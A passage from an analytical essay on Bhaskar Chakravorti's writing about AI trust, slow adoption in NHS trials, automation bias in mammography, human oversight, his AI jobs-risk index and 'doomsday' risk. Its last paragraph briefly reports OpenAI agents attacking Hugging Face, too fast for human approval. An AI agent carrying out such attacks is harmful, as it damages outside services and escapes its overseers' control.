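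The NHS programme shows how slow that change can be. The scheme gave 66 hospital trusts £21 million of government money to introduce AI for chest scans, and its leaders expected the first trusts to start using the AI in December 2023. By June 2025, only 43 of the 66 had started. Ramsay and colleagues trace the delay to legal challenges from unsuccessful bidders, incompatible computer systems and local safety committees that each required their own forms. Some senior clinicians did worry about who would be accountable if AI missed a disease, and the training did not address this. But the researchers mostly interviewed people working on the rollout, so they may have heard too little from sceptics.

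An organisation can also install AI but not benefit because it hasn't changed enough of the surrounding work. The LungIMPACT trial, at five NHS trusts, used AI to move abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* reports that this did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. The trial did not change the rest of the patient's route to diagnosis, and reading an X-ray sooner helps little if the patient then waits just as long for the next test.

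The same could be happening in business. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This result is equally consistent with AI performing poorly, companies failing to reorganise, and employees distrusting AI too much to give it valuable work.

Skills and convenience matter as well. Only 21% of workers in WalkMe's survey agreed that they had adequate tools, and 34% did not know which AI tools their employer approved. The Behavioural Insights Team tested convenience in an experiment that asked people to find answers to questions using UK government webpages. Most participants had a chatbot available. When the chatbot filled a whole page, 53% sent it a message. When it sat in a smaller box in the corner, 31% did in one version and 26% in another. Distrust is unlikely to explain a difference of that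 size, since the main thing that changed was the layout.

### What studies of trust measure

Trust still has the most support in academic research on adoption. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, a Wharton business school report, reviewed 197 articles and found that trust was the most frequently identified predictor of adoption, followed by fear of losing one's job. How often a factor is identified partly depends on how often researchers look for it, so this ranking doesn't show that trust has the largest effect. For example, a study that measures trust but not cost can't show that cost matters more.

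Much of the evidence is also correlational. One article in the review, by Cheng, Li and Xu (2022), relates healthcare workers' trust to their *intention* to adopt diagnostic AI, which may differ from what they later do. Hasija and Esper (2022) used qualitative methods, which can show how people think about trust but can't measure how much it changes their behaviour. The experiments the review cites tend to vary something other than trust. For instance, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2025) tested how incentives and framing affect whether people follow algorithmic advice, and Ju and Aral (2025) ran field experiments on how working with AI agents affects teamwork and productivity.

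Correlations between trust and use are especially hard to interpret because use can also produce trust. In the chatbot experiment, exposure to AI made people considerably more supportive of the government's using it for similar tasks. If people come to trust a tool by using it, users will be more trusting than non-users even where distrust never kept anyone away. The link that Wheeler and colleagues found between trust and delegation could have arisen the same way. The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is better evidence that beliefs affect delegation, because it followed the same people as their beliefs changed, but nobody's job was at stake.

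Distrust is therefore a plausible cause of some slow adoption, but nobody has shown that it is the largest cause. The case for it is stronger when a decision is important and the person making it will take the blame. It is weaker for everyday use, which has spread without general trust.

### Too much trust

People can also trust AI too much. The New Times reports that, in the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI. Both groups would help close the trust gap as Chakravorti defines it, because they are willing to rely on a machine. A better aim is for people to trust AI as far as it is reliable and overrule it when it is wrong.

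To do better than accepting every AI answer, a user needs some idea of *which* answers are wrong, not just how many. Suppose that AI gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a user who knows this and so accepts 90 of them at random. On average the user accepts 81 right answers and nine wrong ones, and rejects nine right answers and one wrong one. That makes 82 correct choices, fewer than the 90 that would come from accepting everything.

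This makes the black box problem more important than it appears from the adoption figures, because a good explanation can help a radiologist spot a bad answer. Chupetlovska and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that explanations can either increase or decrease clinicians' trust in AI. Lower trust can hinder adoption, but it is appropriate when the explanation has exposed an error.

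Mousa describes a 2004 trial that shows how trusting software in the wrong cases can do harm. Specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts caught 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because many doctors assumed that a film without a prompt was clear. The software was primitive by today's standards and only 20 specialists used the prompts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current tools.

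Legal liability can push radiologists in the same direction. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a plaintiff can use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. Patients then undergo follow-up tests they may not need. In a department where radiologists acted on this incentive, they would use AI often and nearly always agree with it, even if they didn't trust it.

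## What did Chakravorti say should be done, and how has the advice changed?

In 2024 Chakravorti recommended putting trained people in charge of AI tools. He still recommends this, but he has become much more alarmed about AI and now also wants companies to disclose the harm it does and governments to share out its gains.

### Putting people in charge

The magazine's summary of *AI's Trust Problem* recommends training, empowering and including people to manage AI tools. This seems to mean teaching people to recognise bad outputs, giving them the authority to reject those outputs, and keeping a role for them when an organisation brings in AI. The result is human oversight, in which a person checks, approves or can override what an AI system does.

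Oversight works best on faults that a person can see in a single output. A lawyer who looks up every citation will catch a hallucinated case, and an alert driver can brake when the car misreads a stop sign. Bias is harder to catch. In the CV experiment by An and colleagues, the effect was too small for a recruiter to notice in any one application, so someone has to compare the scores of thousands of applications to find it.

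Training people to use AI does nothing about several of the twelve risks. An accountant who checks AI's work carefully does not reduce the electricity it uses or the market power of the company that sells it. Training also does not restrain a government that wants to watch its citizens, and it may help police use facial recognition more effectively.

### How well people catch AI's errors

Even where oversight could help, adding a person does not always improve on AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat that standard when people were better than AI at the task, and to fall short of it when AI was better. It also tended to do worse on decisions than on creating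 content. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and a human check could lower accuracy on those. But the experiments mostly tested older systems, and the average result may not apply to people trained to oversee AI.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, which supports Chakravorti's emphasis on training, but it doesn't help enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

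A pilot in Utah reduces human oversight in stages as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions on 5 October without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from an undetected mistake.

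These numbers are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If 3% of the prescriptions were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors among the first 100 patients (0.97¹⁰⁰). A clean record over 500 patients would rule out error rates above roughly 0.6% with about 95% confidence. Both calculations assume that the physician notices every error, which the mammogram experiment gives reason to doubt. Utah could check this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to those the physician reviews, as long as none reached a patient.

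### From one remedy to ten

In May 2025, Chakravorti's advice moved beyond the people who use AI at work. His *Foreign Policy* article *10 New AI Challenges* (Chakravorti, 2025) starts from an executive order by President Trump on AI education for young Americans. Chakravorti suspects that students already know how to use the tools and need to learn more about the problems AI creates. He offers a ten-point lesson plan with one potential remedy for each point. He remarks that "doomers", people who predict catastrophe from AI, had mostly fallen silent although the technology had become no safer.

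Digital Planet's summary mentions deepening inequality and rising energy use among the ten challenges, and says the article urges leaders to act. Both problems were on the 2024 list, and training users better can't solve either of them. Technology companies decide how many data centres to build and how efficiently to run them. Governments can make those companies pay for the pollution and use taxes and benefits to redistribute some of the income from AI. The change of audience therefore corrects a weakness in the 2024 remedy, which left most of the work to people with no control over these decisions.

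### How the jobs index works

In an earlier essay, *How will AI affect workers?*, Chakravorti argued that past waves of technology had followed unpredictable paths and that AI's effect on employment would probably be just as unpredictable. In March 2026 his research centre nevertheless launched the American AI Jobs Risk Index, which covers 784 occupations. Digital Planet (2026) estimates that 9.3 million US jobs are at risk, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million, and that programmers, analysts and managers are among the most exposed. It puts the annual income at risk at $757 billion, or about $81,000 per job, so the losses would fall mainly on well-paid work.

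The index in Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* includes an exposure score for each occupation, based on three earlier studies of how well AI can perform or speed up the work. A separate calculation produces the job-loss figures, starting from what people already do with AI. Chief executives' score of 0.63 therefore does not mean that 63% of them will lose their jobs.

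1. Researchers use records of conversations with two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, to estimate which work activities people are automating. They adjust for how common each activity is in the economy.
2. They assume that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25% automated, and scale the other tasks to match.
3. They move every task forward by the same distance along an S-shaped curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.
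4. They remove the automated share of each task and work out how much of the job is left, and how much expertise the rest requires.
5. They convert those two changes into a change in employment, using a formula that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to recent decades.
6. They reduce the predicted losses for physical jobs, in some cases to zero.

In the formula, fewer tasks mean lower demand for workers, and a need for less expertise means a larger supply of people who can do the job. An occupation can therefore lose many tasks without losing the same share of its workers. If AI takes over the hardest parts of a job, more people can do what remains, which partly offsets the loss.

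The third step has the most effect on the size of the forecast. In its central case, Digital Planet moves every task five units along the curve. The table shows how much of a task the method treats as automated after a move of four, five or six units.

| Automated at the start | After 4 units | After 5 units (central case) | After 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
| 1% | 36% | 60% | 80% |
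| 10% | 86% | 94% | 98% |
| 25% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Tasks that people already automate often end up almost fully automated in every column. The uncertainty is mostly about tasks for which people barely use AI today, where the forecast depends on little data and on the choice of five units. The 25% assumption matters for the same reason. If the true figure were 10%, a task that the method starts at 1% would start at 0.4% and reach only 37% in the central case.

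The five units do not stand for five years either, because Digital Planet writes that there is no set conversion between distance along the curve and time. Yet in its August newsletter, Digital Planet (2026) summarises a *Foreign Policy* article in which Chakravorti says that 9.3 million jobs are at risk "within five years". The deadline is therefore a further judgement about how quickly people will adopt AI. The evidence on slow adoption, such as the delays in the NHS programme, undermines this part of the forecast most.

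The method removes tasks but adds none, so it leaves out any new work that AI creates. This omission is serious because the formula comes from decades in which occupations gained tasks as well as lost them. The income figure could err in the other direction and understate the loss, because it multiplies the lost jobs by each occupation's median pay and ignores any fall in pay among people who keep their jobs. The adjustment for physical work also seems to contain a mistake. The published text converts a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale by subtracting 1 and dividing by 5, when it should divide by 4. If the calculation follows the text, a job rated 4.5 for physical activity keeps a third of its predicted losses instead of none.

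The index also leaves out trust, except to the extent that trust already affects how people use Claude and Copilot. On the shared curve, any task that people have begun to automate eventually approaches full automation, so the curve can't represent the permanent trust gap that Chakravorti described in 2024. An index closer to his own theory would let the automation of some tasks level off well below 100%, because people refuse to let a machine make the final decision.

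### What Chakravorti would do about jobs

Chakravorti has responded to these estimates by asking more of companies and governments. In a CNBC interview summarised by Digital Planet, he said companies should be required to disclose how they deploy AI, how many workers it displaces and what they plan to do for those workers. He also wanted regulators to hold companies accountable for effects on the environment and local communities. The *Foreign Policy* article proposes an "AI dividend" to share productivity gains more widely, and notes that the idea appeals to politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders.

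Disclosure is the most clearly useful of these proposals, because it would help even if the forecast is wrong. Records of actual displacement could replace the assumption that the most vulnerable tasks are 25% automated, and would show within a year or two whether job losses matched the forecast. But companies would have to say what caused each job cut, and many would find it convenient to blame AI or to avoid mentioning it.

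His advice on training has become harder to carry out. He told CNBC that traditional upskilling cannot keep pace with AI, and he has criticised companies for promising to retrain displaced workers without knowing what jobs to prepare them for. The *Foreign Policy* article therefore recommends teaching skills before AI reaches a worker's job. But training workers earlier requires predicting the new jobs further ahead, so his criticism of those companies applies even more strongly to this advice.

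Labour market data do not yet show whether the forecast job losses will come. The studies from the United States and France found that any damage so far falls mainly on young people in exposed occupations. Chakravorti acknowledges that US employers have been rehiring and adding jobs, but calls this the "eye of the hurricane". Rising employment cannot count against a five-year forecast until the five years are nearly over. The caution of his earlier essay seems better supported than any single number from the index, though the index can still show which occupations would be hit first if the losses came.

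### "AI doomsday"

Chakravorti's alarm extends beyond employment. In March 2026 he published another *Foreign Policy* essay, *As an AI Scholar, I Am Now Putting a High Probability...*, in which he calls an AI "doomsday" highly probable. By "doomsday" he means the outcome of converging technological, economic, geopolitical and institutional risks, a convergence he sees in the events of February 2026. Digital Planet (2026) lists battlefield deployments, job cuts and volatile markets among the signs, and describes the danger as AI tipping from "transformative to destabilising". This is broader than human extinction, the example in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and much less exact than Saeri and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths. Chakravorti could therefore think destabilisation highly probable and still consider extinction unlikely.

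The idea of convergence also changes how the risks combine, which Chakravorti calculated in 2024 by adding them together. In an invented example, a market crash and a wave of layoffs each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, both happen in 1% of years. If each raises the chance of the other to 50%, both happen in 5% of years, even though each still happens in 10% of years.

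| | Independent risks | Converging risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of neither | 81% | 85% |
| Chance of exactly one | 18% | 10% |
| Chance of both | 1% | 5% |
| Average damage if both together cost 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average damage if both together cost 40 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Average damage rises only if the two events do more damage together than separately, for instance because a crash leaves governments with less money to support the unemployed. Years with neither event become slightly more common when risks converge, so a quiet year is poor evidence that the danger has passed. Convergence also weakens the 2025 approach of matching each challenge with its own remedy. Breaking the link between the two events would cut the chance of a double crisis from 5% to 1%, even if each event remained just as likely. Still, several bad events in one month do not show that such links exist.

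Chakravorti draws a practical lesson by comparing AI with nuclear weapons rather than with electrification or the Industrial Revolution, the usual comparisons. He sees in both systemic risks, a need for coordination, and early years marked by brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. The comparison is strongest on coordination. A country or company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals without making the world much safer, a problem the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also complained about. But governments would find an AI agreement harder to verify, because a model is software that people can copy, whereas a bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can track.

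*Today's AI Threat*, an earlier essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), objects to comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It calls the analogy misleadingly simple and warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. This objection only partly applies to Chakravorti, who compares the politics of the two technologies more than their effects, but the word "doomsday" invites the reading that CISAC criticises. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further, arguing that frightening stories about AI spread because they attract attention and that exaggerated fear leads to bad policy. That is a reason to be suspicious of predictions of doom in general, but it can't show that a particular one is false.

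### Distrust as job protection

In July 2026, Chakravorti returned to his 2024 advice for a different purpose. In *The Messi Test and how the Spaniards messed with it* (2026), he used that month's football World Cup final to ask which work is safest from AI. He named five attributes of such work: knowledge that people cannot put into words, improvisation in open-ended situations, value that depends on a person being present, a trust gap, and skill spread across a team. He drew the last from Spain, whose collective play defeated Lionel Messi's Argentina.

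Chakravorti illustrates the trust gap with the tournament's offside system. Cameras tracked up to 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second, but a person had to validate the system's alert before the referee acted on it. He concludes that society does not yet trust the algorithm to make the final decision. He advises companies to train the people who confirm AI's decisions, and suggests their jobs may become the most valuable of all.

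In 2024 the trust gap was an obstacle to adoption, but here it protects workers. Both can be true, though narrowing the gap weakens that protection. In Utah, for example, each patient needs less of a doctor's time as the pilot goes on. Validation jobs will last only if AI keeps moving into new tasks that people are reluctant to hand over, or if the law still requires a human signature after the system has proved reliable.

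Companies would also need people able to do this work. Chakravorti warns them against replacing junior staff with AI, noting that the teenage Spanish footballer Lamine Yamal had spent about a decade in Barcelona's academy. The mammogram experiment supports the warning, since the least experienced radiologists were the worst at rejecting wrong advice. But a company that pays to train juniors may lose them to a competitor that did not, so appealing to employers' foresight may not be enough.

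Chakravorti's latest work extends oversight beyond the individual workplace. Digital Planet now has a Register of AI Risks & Remedies, which covers how much harm each risk can do, whom it affects, how soon, and whether any remedy is ready. The 2024 list included none of this. Chakravorti has also called for a "Public Risk Statement" in Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares. By his count, the prospectus has 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors, but it has little on the risks to the wider public.

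In a keynote on AI agents, he argued that companies and governments must coordinate oversight as quickly as the technology develops. The offside official had to confirm one alert while the game was stopped, but no trained person could have been fast enough to approve each action of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Overseers will need to limit in advance what agents can reach, and use other software to decide which actions a person should see.
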